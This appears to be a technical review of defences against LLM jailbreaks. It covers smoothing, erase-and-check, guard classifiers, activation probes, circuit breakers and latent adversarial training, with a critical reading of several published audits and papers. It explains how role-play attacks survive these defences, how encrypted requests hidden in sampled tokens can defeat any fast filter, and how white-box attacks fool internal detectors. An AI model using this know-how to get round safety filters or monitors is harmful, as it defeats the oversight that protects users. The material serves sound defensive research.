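An application can alter every prompt before the model sees it, rather than blocking suspicious ones. In paraphrasing, a second model rewrites the prompt. A gibberish suffix is unlikely to survive this because it depends on an exact string of tokens, but the request itself remains. The model then receives a plain harmful request and should refuse it, so paraphrasing relies on the model's own safety training.

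Semantic smoothing extends this to several rewrites of the prompt, made by summarising it, translating it, replacing words with synonyms or making other changes that keep the meaning. The model answers each rewrite, a judge labels the answers, and the majority label decides the outcome.

SmoothLLM, by Robey and colleagues, uses random noise instead. It makes $N$ copies of the prompt, changes a fraction $q$ of the characters in each, and collects an answer to every copy. A classifier marks each answer as jailbroken or not, and the system returns the majority outcome. The method comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that covers all attacks of a specified kind. The attack has to be a suffix that is "$k$-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails once at least $k$ of the suffix's characters change. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the noise breaks the jailbreak in one copy.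 The probability that the defence succeeds is then

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t}$$

With ten copies and $\alpha = 0.8$, this comes to 99.4%. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it is 3.3%, because a vote amplifies whichever outcome is more common.

The value of $\alpha$ depends on how much of the prompt the attack occupies and how fragile it is. Suppose the last 100 characters of a 200-character prompt are an adversarial suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 20 of the prompt's characters at random. About ten changes will land in the suffix. If five are enough to break the attack, $\alpha$ is close to 1. If the attack would survive 30 changes, 20 can never break it, so $\alpha$ is zero and the certificate guarantees nothing. The defender has to assume that an attack is fragile, because they can't prove it.

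Pratap and colleagues point out that with fewer than six noisy copies, even a unanimous vote can't establish at the usual 95% confidence level that most such copies would be safe.

### Erase-and-check

Erase-and-check, by Kumar and colleagues, tries to remove the text an attacker has added to a prompt. In its simplest form, it deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to a limit of $d$ tokens. A safety filter checks the original and every shortened version, and the system blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

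Let $P$ be a harmful prompt and $s$ a suffix of at most $d$ tokens. One of the shortened versions of $P+s$ must be exactly $P$. If $\mathrm{EC}$ and $\mathrm{F}$ equal 1 when erase-and-check and the filter respectively flag a prompt, and 0 otherwise, then on average over harmful prompts

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{EC}(P+s)\big] \ge \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{F}(P)\big]$$

A filter that catches 92% of plain harmful prompts will therefore catch at least 92% of them when an attacker adds any such suffix. Kumar and colleagues' two filters had certified accuracies of 92% and 99%.

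This guarantee is stronger than SmoothLLM's in one respect, because it doesn't require the attack to be fragile. But it holds only if the attack is added text of limited length and the filter classifies the remaining text as harmful. Other versions of the method delete tokens from elsewhere in the prompt, which requires many more checks.

Every extra check adds another chance of a false alarm. If a filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, checking a prompt and 20 shortened versions of it would wrongly block 19% of harmless prompts. The real figure should be lower, because the versions are similar and a filter tends to treat similar texts alike.

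### Guard classifiers

A guard classifier learns from labelled examples to judge whether text is acceptable. Llama Guard, a widely used family of these classifiers from Meta, began with a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to assign a prompt, or a prompt with its answer, to categories of risk. The application then blocks the text or lets it through. Companies that sell access to models run more elaborate classifiers in their products.

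Classifiers that check the model's answer have an advantage against jailbreaks over those that check the prompt, because an attacker can disguise a request in many ways but usually still needs the answer to contain usable forbidden content. However, the model has to write at least part of the answer before the classifier can judge it. A classifier on the prompt can act earlier, but it has to predict what the model will do with the request.

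The main weakness of both input and output filters is coverage. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *DoubtProbe* that a guard classifier may lag behind new kinds of attack because it learned from a limited set of examples, and that broadening its training may make it refuse more harmless requests. Even a small false-positive rate matters when attacks are rare. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack, and a guard catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests. In 100,000 requests, it will block 95 attacks and 999 harmless requests, so more than nine in ten blocked requests will be harmless.

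A trained classifier can still rely on the form of a text rather than its meaning, as one that has learned to recognise gibberish suffixes does. Erase-and-check uses both, since its deletions are based on an assumption about the attack's form and its filter classifies text by meaning.

### An audit with fluent attacks

In August 2026, Pratap and colleagues published an audit of six input-side defences against fluent attacks, which are written in ordinary language and which they call "semantic". They collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources, many of which used role play, invented personas or hypothetical stories, and ran them on six openly released models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers, and three people checked a sample of its labels. With repeated settings and a separate test on longer conversations, the audit produced 13,800 records.

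For each defence, the researchers wrote down its main assumption and predicted what the results would look like if the assumption were false. They did this before inspecting the data, which makes the study more persuasive than if they had explained any failures afterwards. The attacks weren't adapted to any defence, so a failure can't be blamed on an unusually determined attacker.

Self-denoised smoothing hides 30% of a prompt's tokens, asks the model to fill the gaps, and takes a vote over seven such copies.

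| Defence | Mean ASR | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Highest of the other four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3% | 24% | 56% | 0% |
| SmoothLLM | 15.2% | 38% | 49% | 4% |
| Erase-and-check | 13.2% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
| Self-denoised smoothing | 10.7% | 36% | 28% | 0% |
| Semantic smoothing | 16.0% | 32% | 62.5% | 1.5% |
| Perplexity filter | 11.5% | 11% | 52% | 5% |

No defence lowered the mean attack success rate by more than 2.7 percentage points. But four of the six models refused every prompt even without a defence, so the defences could lower the rate only for Phi-4 and Granite 4.1.

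Pratap and colleagues attribute the failures to three assumptions. SmoothLLM and erase-and-check both assume that the attack is confined to one part of the prompt. A role-play prompt has no separable part that makes the attack succeed, and changing a few letters doesn't alter the story. Deleting the last 10%, 30% or 50% of each prompt gave exactly the same attack success rate, 13.16%, although the deepest cut removed 198 tokens on average. One would expect this result if the attack is spread through the whole prompt.

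In 283 of the erase-and-check records, every shortened version was unsafe, and the audit counts 91 of these as jailbreaks that the defence missed. Erase-and-check blocks a prompt if even one version is flagged, so these counts make sense only if "unsafe" describes something other than the filter's verdict, such as the model's answers. In any case, a filter that detected the harmful purpose of the full role-play prompt would have blocked it without deleting anything. The failure is therefore partly the filter's, and erase-and-check might have done well with a filter that was better at judging meaning.

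Semantic smoothing and self-denoised smoothing assume that rewording a prompt removes the attack. But fluent attacks work through their story, which a faithful paraphrase keeps. Similarly, a model asked to restore the hidden words of a role-play prompt tends to rebuild the role play. Self-denoised smoothing nevertheless halved Granite's attack success rate, a change far too large to be due to chance. Pratap and colleagues dismiss the method as adding noise, partly because Phi-4's rate rose by 12 points, but that rise wasn't statistically significant. A fairer conclusion is that the method helped one of the two vulnerable models and had an uncertain effect on the other.

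Perplexity filters rely on attacks having unusual perplexity scores. The filter flagged none of the 3,000 records, and all 346 successful jailbreaks passed it. The sample is effectively smaller than 3,000, because the records cover the same 100 prompts on six models at five thresholds, and a prompt that passes the lowest threshold must pass the higher ones. Alon and Kamfonas had warned that their method fails on human-written prompts, so the result is not surprising.

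The sixth defence, a monitor that scores a conversation after each turn, relies on the same assumption. The published method doesn't specify how to combine the scores, so Pratap and colleagues chose a standard rule for detecting a change. This rule adds up the evidence of harm and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. They tested the monitor on attacks spread over four harmless-looking turns. The attacks succeeded in 2,526 of 6,000 conversations, and the monitor caught only 306 of these, or 12%. It also raised an alarm in 15% of the conversations without a jailbreak. The audit calls these false positives, but they seem to have been failed attacks, and it isn't a mistake to flag a failed attack. The audit also didn't run the same attacks without the monitor, so it can't show whether the monitor reduced the ASR.

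Pratap and colleagues also claim that defences sometimes make models less safe, because 11 of the 30 results for single prompts were worse than with no defence. Two of those 11 belong to the perplexity filter, which never fired and so could hardly have caused a model to comply. With the same filter, Phi-4's ASR fell from 24% to 11%. A separate rule based on token ratios blocked some prompts and may explain part of the fall, but random variation between runs could also be large. Their main example of harm is the rise in Phi-4's ASR from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM. The p-value is about 0.03, but they made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons, so we would expect about one result of this size by chance alone. The audit is good evidence that these defences give little protection against fluent jailbreaks, but only weak evidence that they do harm.

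### Suffix filtering and structural checks

A filter for form can do much better where the assumptions hold. Khachaturov and Mullins built one for adversarial suffixes. One small model splits the prompt into segments, and another, BERT, labels each as ordinary or adversarial. A few rules then clean up isolated labels, and the software deletes the adversarial segments and passes on the rest. They trained BERT on harmless instructions with suffixes attached, using about 290,000 of the 420,000 suffixes they collected and keeping the rest for validation and testing. The two models together have only 387 million parameters.

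| Model under attack | ASR without the filter | ASR with the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 81.1% | 1.8% |
| Llama 2 7B, newer attack | 93.1% | 4.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 92.1% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4, newer attack | 18.4% | 3.9% |

These are large reductions, and the test was demanding, because an attack counted as successful if any of 20 suffixes worked. However, the abstract's claim of an ASR below 4% leaves out the result for GPT-3.5. In one failure, the filter removed most of a suffix but left two ordinary words attached to the request, which were enough for the attack to succeed. The generators that produced the test suffixes belong to the same family as those that produced the training data, so the experiment shows little about unfamiliar kinds of suffix. Khachaturov and Mullins acknowledge that an attack with no distinct suffix might escape the filter altogether. The filter impaired ordinary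 use only slightly on most tests, although accuracy on one language benchmark fell by up to 5%.

DoubtProbe, which Yin and colleagues published in June 2026, targets the many jailbreaks that break up a harmful request and hide the parts, for example in a piece of code that the model has to complete. One language model extracts a structured outline of the prompt. Another reconstructs the prompt from the outline alone, and a third step compares the reconstruction with the original. If the outline missed hidden content, the reconstruction will miss it too, and the system treats the mismatch as evidence of deception. A separate check assesses directly whether the original prompt is harmful. The system blocks any prompt that fails either check.

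On Qwen2.5-72B, the two checks lowered the mean attack success rate across nine sets of attacks from 23.7% to 3.3%, and wrongly refused 1.9% of harmless requests. Results with each check switched off show how much each one contributes.

| Defence | Role-play prompts | Fluent prompts rewritten by another model | Requests hidden in code and ciphers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8% | 45.1% | 15.2% |
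| Structural check only | 42.3% | 34.2% | 0.4% |
| Check of meaning only | 32.6% | 4.9% | 8.7% |
| Both | 24.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% |

The structural check nearly eliminates the hidden requests but does almost nothing against role play, which is consistent with the audit. The check of meaning does far better on fluent prompts generated by another model, so fluency alone doesn't defeat a surface defence. Role play accounts for more than four fifths of the remaining attack success rate. Attacks designed against the full system succeeded up to 22% of the time.

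The 24.9% attack success rate for role play is doubtful. The structural check alone lowers the rate by 0.5 points and the meaning check alone by 10.2, so a system that blocks whatever either check blocks should lower it by at most 10.7 points, to about 32%. The extra improvement must come from variation between runs or a difference in set-up that Yin and colleagues don't explain.

Their comparison with other defences also needs care. SmoothLLM had a mean ASR of 0.4% in their tests, much lower than in the audit, but it refused 96% of harmless requests, and Llama Guard 3 refused 81%. Rates that high would make a product unusable, so they may be partly due to how these baselines were set up. The results still show why an ASR is hard to interpret without a measure of over-refusal, and Pratap and colleagues did not measure refusals of ordinary harmless requests.

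DoubtProbe reports an added delay of only 5%, because its checks run while the main model writes its answer. This figure understates the added computation, since the checks use a language model of 72 billion parameters, the same size as the model they protect. DoubtProbe therefore needs far more computation than a small suffix classifier.

### A theoretical limit on filtering

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can tell certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. In the proof, the filter can learn from the model's answers but can't see inside the model. The proof also assumes that innocent prompts are many and varied, and that time-lock puzzles exist.

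A time-lock puzzle is quick to make but slow to solve, even with many computers working at once. The best-known version asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where $n$ is the product of two secret prime numbers. The solver has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by $n$. With $n = 33$, $r = 2$ and $t = 5$, the successive results are 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4. Someone who knows that $33 = 3 \times 11$ can take a shortcut. The exponent $2^5 = 32$ can be replaced by its remainder after division by $(3-1)(11-1) = 20$, which is 12, and $2^{12}$ also leaves a remainder of 4. For large primes and a $t$ of a billion, the solver needs a billion squarings, while the shortcut remains short. Nobody has proved that solvers can't do better, but cryptographers have long believed it.

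The attacker then has to hide the puzzle in an innocent-looking prompt. A language model uses random numbers to pick each token, so whoever controls those numbers controls the text. Suppose "cats" and "dogs" are equally likely to come next. The attacker can write "cats" for a 0 and "dogs" for a 1, and anyone who knows the model's probabilities can read the digit back. If the hidden digits look random, the words appear with their usual frequencies and the prompt reads like any other.

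The attack combines these two steps. The attacker encrypts a harmful request so that the solution to the puzzle is the key, then uses the puzzle and the encrypted request in place of random digits when generating an innocent-looking prompt. The specially built model recovers the digits, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The digits look random to a filter without enough time to solve the puzzle, so it can't block these prompts without blocking innocent ones at nearly the same rate.

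The proof covers only filters that take far fewer than $t^{\epsilon}$ steps, where $t$ is the number of steps needed to solve the puzzle and $\epsilon$ is a constant below 1. If $\epsilon$ were 0.5 and the puzzle took a trillion steps, the proof would cover only filters that take well under a million. Two further theorems remove this limit and cover any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual mathematical standard for feasible computing. However, they require the model to share a secret key with the attacker or have a public key that the attacker can use, so the model is in effect set up to help the attacker, much like one with a planted backdoor.

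Ball and colleagues extend the argument to filters that rewrite prompts. If a watermark (a hidden statistical mark in text) can survive a certain class of edits, a harmful message hidden in the same way can survive a filter that makes only those edits. In the audit, role play also survived paraphrasing, though for the simpler reason that its meaning was not hidden.

Ball and colleagues prove that an output filter may fail even if it has more computing power than the model. This result requires the harm itself to be hard to recognise. In the proof, whether an answer is harmful depends on a message locked inside it, which no feasible filter can read. They accept that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem has little bearing on plain instructions for making a weapon. It is more relevant to a long business plan or a complex program whose consequences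 are hard to foresee.

The step from these theorems to real models is the weakest part of the argument. Ball and colleagues prove that some models defeat external filters, but they conclude more broadly that such filters can't make a model safe. The models in their proof recover random digits from prompts and use them to solve puzzles, which ordinary chatbots don't do. They reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that cost its victims more than $60 million in 2016. A milder form of this imbalance could also arise without cryptography, because a large model may understand a language or an encoding that a small guard can't read.

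The main theorem also leaves open what a filter as capable as the model could do. A separate filter of this kind would be more useful than Ball and colleagues suggest. They see little point in one because its owner could use it in place of the untrusted model and would still have to make the filter itself safe. But an attacker can exploit the conflict between a model's training to help and its training to refuse, whereas a filter only has to classify text. The attacker would also have to fool both models with the same text.

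The problem also changes if a monitor has access to the model's internal state. In the construction for prompts, the model must decrypt the harmful request to answer it. A monitor that could read the internal state at that point wouldn't have to solve the puzzle, although the theorem doesn't show that anyone could build one.

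## Defences on internal representations

A monitor inside the model may also help against ordinary jailbreaks, which are much simpler than the encrypted requests in Ball and colleagues' proof, because a disguise that gets past a text filter may still leave traces in the activations. Some internal defences read the activations and raise an alarm, while others train the model so that harmful requests lead to different activations. Both need access to the model's internals, so a business that rents a model through a text-only service can't add either one itself.

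### Training a probe and setting its threshold

The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies each number in an activation $h$ by a learned weight, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and turns the total into a probability that the prompt is harmful:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers, (1.5, 0.5), and the probe had learned the weights (2, −1) and a constant of −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of about 0.82.

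To train the probe, researchers run the model on prompts labelled harmful ($y=1$) or harmless ($y=0$), save the activations, and adjust $w$ and $b$ to reduce the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

A harmful prompt that scores 0.82 adds 0.20 to the sum, while a harmless prompt with the same score adds 1.70. The model's own weights stay fixed. For activations of 4,096 numbers, the probe has only 4,097 numbers to learn. It also uses activations the model computes anyway, so it needs far less compute than a guard model.

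The defender must then choose the score that triggers a block. A threshold of 0.5 is common, but a more careful method is to set the threshold using scores from a set of harmless prompts. If 50 out of 1,000 harmless prompts score above 0.7, a threshold of 0.7 gives a false positive rate of 5%. That rate holds only for prompts like those in the set, and people writing crime fiction might trigger many more false alarms. To compare probes without choosing a threshold, researchers often use AUROC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

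### Sentinel and its choice of layers

In *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* (USENIX Security 2026), Liu, He and colleagues present Sentinel, a detector that uses activations from several layers at once. They studied seven open models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. At each layer they trained a probe on the activation of the prompt's last token, because that position has access to the whole prompt. The probes are small neural networks with 100 hidden units, which can draw curved boundaries, unlike linear probes.

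They then altered harmful prompts in sixteen ways, from adding a few words to wrapping the request in role play, and checked which layers still detected them. In Llama-3.1-8B, text placed before the request left detection strong in early layers but weakened it in deep ones. Text placed after the request weakened detection mostly in the middle layers. No layer caught every prompt, but the layers tended to miss different ones. Sentinel therefore starts with the layers whose probes separate the classes well and keeps only those that react differently from the layers already chosen. It feeds the activations from five to eight layers, depending on the model, into one final classifier.

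The training data was narrow. The harmful class was 1,000 captions generated from explicit images, and the harmless class was 1,000 descriptions of domestic scenes that a language model wrote to match the captions in structure. The table compares Sentinel, applied to six of the models, with an ordinary classifier trained to recognise sexual and other unsafe text.

| Test set | Sentinel accuracy | Sentinel AUROC | Text classifier accuracy | Text classifier AUROC |
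|---|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt, disguised sexual prompts | 93–96% | 0.94–1.00 | 89% | 0.90 |
| I2P, violent, hateful and sexual prompts | 88–97% | 0.88–1.00 | 63% | 0.66 |
| MMA, prompts altered to pass filters | 96–99% | 0.94–1.00 | 94% | 0.97 |
| Labelled, from tweets and lists of harmful behaviour | 84–85% | 0.60–0.78 | 84% | 0.84 |

The first three sets consist of prompts for image generators, so they resemble the training data. Only the fourth set tests new subject matter, and on it the text classifier ranked prompts better than Sentinel did for every model. On Qwen3-4B, Sentinel's AUROC was 0.60, only slightly better than guessing. A detector that ranks prompts this poorly can still reach 84% accuracy if most of the prompts have the same label.

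Sentinel's accuracy on a collection of 5,000 jailbreak prompts was 91%, compared with 67% to 72% for three other internal detectors. This figure is little evidence of how often Sentinel raises false alarms, because it matches the share of jailbreak prompts that Liu and colleagues say they flagged in Llama-3.1-8B, and a detector that flagged every prompt would have scored 100% on that measure. Their main results include accuracy and AUROC but no separate false positive rate for the finished detector. Sentinel's accuracy was 97% on a mix of harmless conversations and conversations that spread a harmful request over several turns.

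Liu and colleagues attribute many jailbreaks to later layers overriding a signal in the middle layers that correlates with harmful prompts, so the model complies. The best evidence is that fluent disguises reduced the models' refusals by 41%, while the performance of middle-layer probes fell by only 6%. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that a harmfulness signal can survive a successful jailbreak. It also supports using a separate detector, since a model can fail to act on information that a probe can read.

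A white-box attacker always fooled a version of the detector that read a single layer, and fooled the full version in up to 58% of attempts. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that accuracy stays above 94% under white-box adaptive prompting.

### Whether probes recognise harm or wording

Probes can separate malicious prompts from harmless ones using features unrelated to harm. *False Sense of Security* (Cheng Wang and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection after finding that probes for malicious prompts did poorly on data unlike their training sets. Simple classifiers that only count short runs of words did about as well as the probes. In controlled experiments, the probes relied on trigger words and on the form of an instruction, such as a request to write a guide.

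This would explain several of Sentinel's results. Detection was weak at the initial embedding layer, before any processing, but rose sharply after the first layer and stayed high. A single layer can do little to determine a prompt's purpose, so the signal at that depth probably comes largely from vocabulary. Domestic descriptions match explicit captions in structure, but the words still differ. Learning the vocabulary of the training captions would also explain the probes' poor ranking on the fourth test set.

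A probe that relies on wording can still be useful, because it is fast and needs little compute. But if a word counter does equally well, the probe's success is no evidence that internal defences can detect anything that surface defences miss. Sentinel's resistance to role play and other disguises is some evidence that it doesn't rely on wording alone, although many disguises leave the original harmful words in the prompt. Harmless prompts that contain alarming words would be a stronger test.

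Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*. They call such prompts pseudo-malicious, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to look out for. Their detector, MTK, tracks which known prompts a new prompt most resembles as it passes through the model's layers, rather than looking for a fixed pattern in the activations.

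The defender first collects 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts as a reference set. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 from nearest to farthest by the distance of their activations from the new prompt's. It then averages the ranks of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If these are the ten closest prompts overall, the average is 5.5. If 20 malicious prompts are closer, they rank 21 to 30 and the average is 25.5. The paper calls the list of averages across layers a trajectory.

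MTK learns only from the trajectories of harmless prompts, so it needs no examples of jailbreaks. It uses an isolation forest, a standard method for finding outliers. The forest splits the data repeatedly at random points, and an unusual trajectory tends to end up alone after fewer splits than a typical one. MTK blocks prompts that are more unusual than, say, 95% of harmless prompts.

The researchers tested MTK on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and ten kinds of jailbreak. MTK had a better AUROC than seven other defences in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and attack. The researchers also compared detection and false positives on suffix attacks found by gradient search. HiddenDetect measures how closely activations align with a refusal direction, HSF is a classifier on the last layer, and SelfDefend asks a language model to judge the prompt.

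| Detector | Attacks detected | False positives, ordinary prompts | False positives, pseudo-malicious prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 95% | 5% | 2% |
| SmoothLLM | 95% | 6% | 4% |
| HiddenDetect | 83% | 5% | 6% |
| HSF | 38% | 5% | 32% |
| SelfDefend | 99% | 4% | 55% |

MTK's result partly answers the objection about wording, because a detector that mainly reacted to alarming words would flag far more than 2% of these prompts. HSF does seem to react mainly to such words, so reading activations isn't enough by itself to avoid the problem. SelfDefend had the same problem, even though it uses a language model, which should be able to understand the shopkeeper's question.

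A quarter of MTK's harmless reference prompts were pseudo-malicious, which helped its results. When the researchers gave the other detectors similar examples, their false positives mostly fell, but most of them also caught a smaller share of attacks. HiddenDetect's detection rate fell from 83% to 80%, and some other methods' rates fell much more. MTK's advantage therefore doesn't come only from its data.

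SmoothLLM only adds noise to text, yet it did almost as well as MTK on these attacks, so the comparison can't show that internal detection is necessary for them. SmoothLLM relies on adversarial suffixes being fragile, and those found by gradient search are. MTK's mean AUROC of 0.94 across all ten attacks on Llama-2 is better evidence that it works on more than one kind of attack, since some of the ten use readable text.

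The reference set could also make the task easier than it would be in practice. Zhang and colleagues generated all their jailbreaks from AdvBench, a list of harmful requests, and also name it as a possible source of malicious reference prompts. If the reference set includes the same requests, a jailbreak may lie close to the one it came from. This is less worrying because they say that the reference and evaluation data come from different datasets and that results stay consistent when they change the source of the reference prompts.

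When attackers optimised against the detector, MTK still caught 76% of their prompts on Llama-2 and 85% on Vicuna, while four other internal detectors caught between 0% and 28%.

MTK's results for one kind of jailbreak suggest that what Khanna and colleagues call latent camouflage is only partial. The prompts lay closer to malicious examples in the middle layers and moved towards harmless ones after about layer 22. A detector that reads activations across all the layers can use this shift as a warning. The comparison with AVQI is inexact, however, because MTK reads prompts before the model has answered, whereas AVQI compares the activations for finished answers.

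### Skipping layers when a probe fires

Most applications would block a prompt that a detector flags, but Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, tried to interrupt the attack while the model was running. Their method skips the layers where the signs of a jailbreak are strongest, passing the activations unchanged to the next layer.

They first compress the activations. For each layer they stack the activations of many prompts into a block of numbers $x_{ntk}$, where $n$ is the prompt, $t$ the token's position and $k$ the place in the activation. They then approximate the block as a sum of 20 simple patterns:

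$$x_{ntk} \approx \sum_{r=1}^{20} a_{nr}\,b_{tr}\,c_{kr}$$

Each prompt now has 20 numbers, $a_{n1}$ to $a_{n20}$, which measure how strongly it contains each pattern. A prompt of 100 tokens would otherwise have about 400,000 numbers at a layer of typical size. A small classifier uses the 20 numbers to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts.

The researchers examined eight models, including versions of Llama, Mistral and GPT-J before and after they had learned to follow instructions, and Mamba, which has a different architecture from the others. Jailbreaks became separable within the first few layers of all eight. The paper reports F1 scores, which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, but no false positive rate for detection alone. Jailbreaks were separable even in models with no safety training, which never acquired a refusal signal that the classifier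 could depend on. This suggests that the classifier had learned what jailbreak prompts look like.

To test layer skipping, Kadali and Papalexakis used a version of Llama-3.1-8B with its refusal behaviour deliberately removed. They skipped every layer that gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7.

| What the method skips | Jailbreaks stopped | Harmless prompts answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Whole layer outputs | 78 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
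| Attention components only | 61 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

With only 100 jailbreaks, the true rate at which skipping layers stops them could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 85%. Broken, repetitive or cut-off text also counted as a successful defence, so the method may often have damaged the answer rather than made the model refuse. This is acceptable for an attacker's request, but not for the six harmless prompts whose answers the method spoiled.

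The published results also don't include how many of the 100 jailbreaks would have produced harmful answers with no layers skipped. If 15 would have failed anyway, the method prevented at most 63 harmful answers. A model without refusals is also an odd test, because an attacker could ask it for forbidden content without a jailbreak. Using one lets the researchers rule out the model's own refusals as the cause, but it doesn't show whether skipping layers would help or harm a model with intact safety training, which might need some of the skipped layers to refuse.

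The test prompts and the jailbreaks used for training were separate sets from the same public collection. None of the test prompts came from an automated search. Most of the 22 jailbreaks that got through gave the model a persona and repeatedly told it to stay in character. Role play was also the hardest case for the text-based checks in DoubtProbe, so reading activations doesn't seem to have removed that difficulty.

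### Circuit breakers

Training can change the activations themselves, which removes the need for a separate monitor. Zou, Phan and colleagues proposed an influential method of this kind in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024). Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, whereas circuit breaking disrupts the activations that the model needs to write harmful text.

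The method keeps a frozen copy of the model and trains another copy on two sets of text, a harmful set and an ordinary set. If $h_0$ is an activation in the frozen copy and $h$ the corresponding activation in the copy being trained, the loss is

$$L = c_1\max\big(0,\cos(h_0(x_{\text{harm}}),h(x_{\text{harm}}))\big) + c_2\,\lVert h_0(x_{\text{ok}})-h(x_{\text{ok}})\rVert$$

At the start the two copies are identical, so the cosine is 1 and the second term is zero. Training turns the activations for harmful text until they are at a right angle to their original direction, where the first term reaches zero. The second term penalises any change to the activations for ordinary text. The coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$ change during training to shift the emphasis from disrupting the harmful activations to preserving the ordinary ones.

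The training's advantage over a probe is that it doesn't require examples of jailbreaks, because it acts on the harmful answer, which many different attacks have in common. If an attack gets past the model's refusal, the output should still become incoherent as the model begins to write the harmful text, often turning into nonsense. In the original tests on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, compliance with harmful requests fell by nearly 90% across a range of attacks, with little loss on ordinary benchmarks.

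Later tests were less favourable. Schwinn and Geisler (2024) attacked the models by changing the vectors that represent the input tokens, which requires access to the weights, and reached a success rate of 100%. Nathaniel Li and colleagues (2024) then asked skilled people to attack several defended models over multiple turns. The attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time, although the same defences had reported rates below 10% against automated single-turn attacks. Circuit breakers therefore seem to make attacks harder without removing the model's ability to write harmful text. This is plausible because the disruption covers text that resembles the harmful training set, and a patient attacker can lead the model to similar content in a different way.

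### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training, often shortened to LAT, prepares the model for attacks that nobody has written yet. In ordinary adversarial training, developers search for prompts that make the model misbehave and train it to resist them, but this search is slow and can cover only a small part of all possible text. LAT searches among changes to the activations instead. It solves

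$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}\ L\big(f_\theta(x;\,h+\delta),\,y\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $h$ for its activations at chosen layers, and $y$ for the desired answer. The inner step looks for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that pushes the model furthest from that answer. The outer step adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer despite the change. Any attack in text must affect the activations in order to work, so a model that resists the worst change of size $\epsilon$ should resist every attack whose effect at those layers is smaller. Training finds this worst change only approximately, however, and an attack whose effect is larger than $\epsilon$ falls outside the protection altogether.

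Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2024) used a targeted version of latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its activations are altered to push it towards a particular harmful answer. It protected models from jailbreaks better than a leading form of adversarial training on prompts, with a small fraction of the computation. It also weakened backdoors without the trainers knowing the trigger, because a suitable change to the activations can have the same effect as the trigger phrase.

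Li and colleagues tested their multi-turn attacks on a model trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), and it resisted them no better than the other models did. In 2025, Abbas and colleagues found that LAT had concentrated refusal in fewer dimensions. This made the model more resistant to attacks that remove a refusal direction taken from another model, but more vulnerable when the attacker took the direction from the LAT model itself. An attacker needs the model's weights to do this, but the finding suggests that training against one set of internal changes can make a different change more effective.

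### Safe answers from vulnerable activations

Researchers usually judge these methods by whether attacks on the finished model still succeed. Jiang and colleagues (June 2026) object that a model can behave safely while its representations remain vulnerable, so an audit of answers alone could approve a model that a small internal change would make unsafe. Circuit breakers, for example, did well against many prompts but failed completely when attackers changed the input vectors.

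How much an internal weakness matters depends on the attacker's access. Someone who can only enter text can't set activations directly, so they can't exploit a weakness that no text can trigger. If the developer releases the weights, an attacker can make any internal change or train the model further. An internal weakness is still a concern in a closed model, because failing to find a prompt that exploits it doesn't prove that none exists.

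Conversely, a model could score badly on an internal measure because the measure picked up topic or format, yet still resist attacks well. An internal audit is therefore useful only if its score predicts which attacks will succeed. Khanna and colleagues intended AVQI for this purpose, but its faults make it a poor basis for an audit.

### GRACE

Khanna and colleagues designed GRACE to correct what they see as the weakness of DPO, that it trains preferences between answers and leaves the activations unorganised. GRACE uses the same pooled vectors as AVQI, which average an answer's activations over all layers with learned weights. Write $\tilde h_s$, $\tilde h_u$ and $\tilde h_j$ for the pooled vectors of a safe answer, an unsafe one and a jailbreak answer. The loss has three parts:

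$$L = L_{\text{pref}} + L_{\text{sep}} + L_{\text{merge}}$$

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \max(0,\,M-\lVert\tilde h_s-\tilde h_u\rVert)+\max(0,\,M-\lVert\tilde h_s-\tilde h_j\rVert)$$

$$L_{\text{merge}} = \max(0,\,\lVert\tilde h_u-\tilde h_j\rVert-\delta)$$

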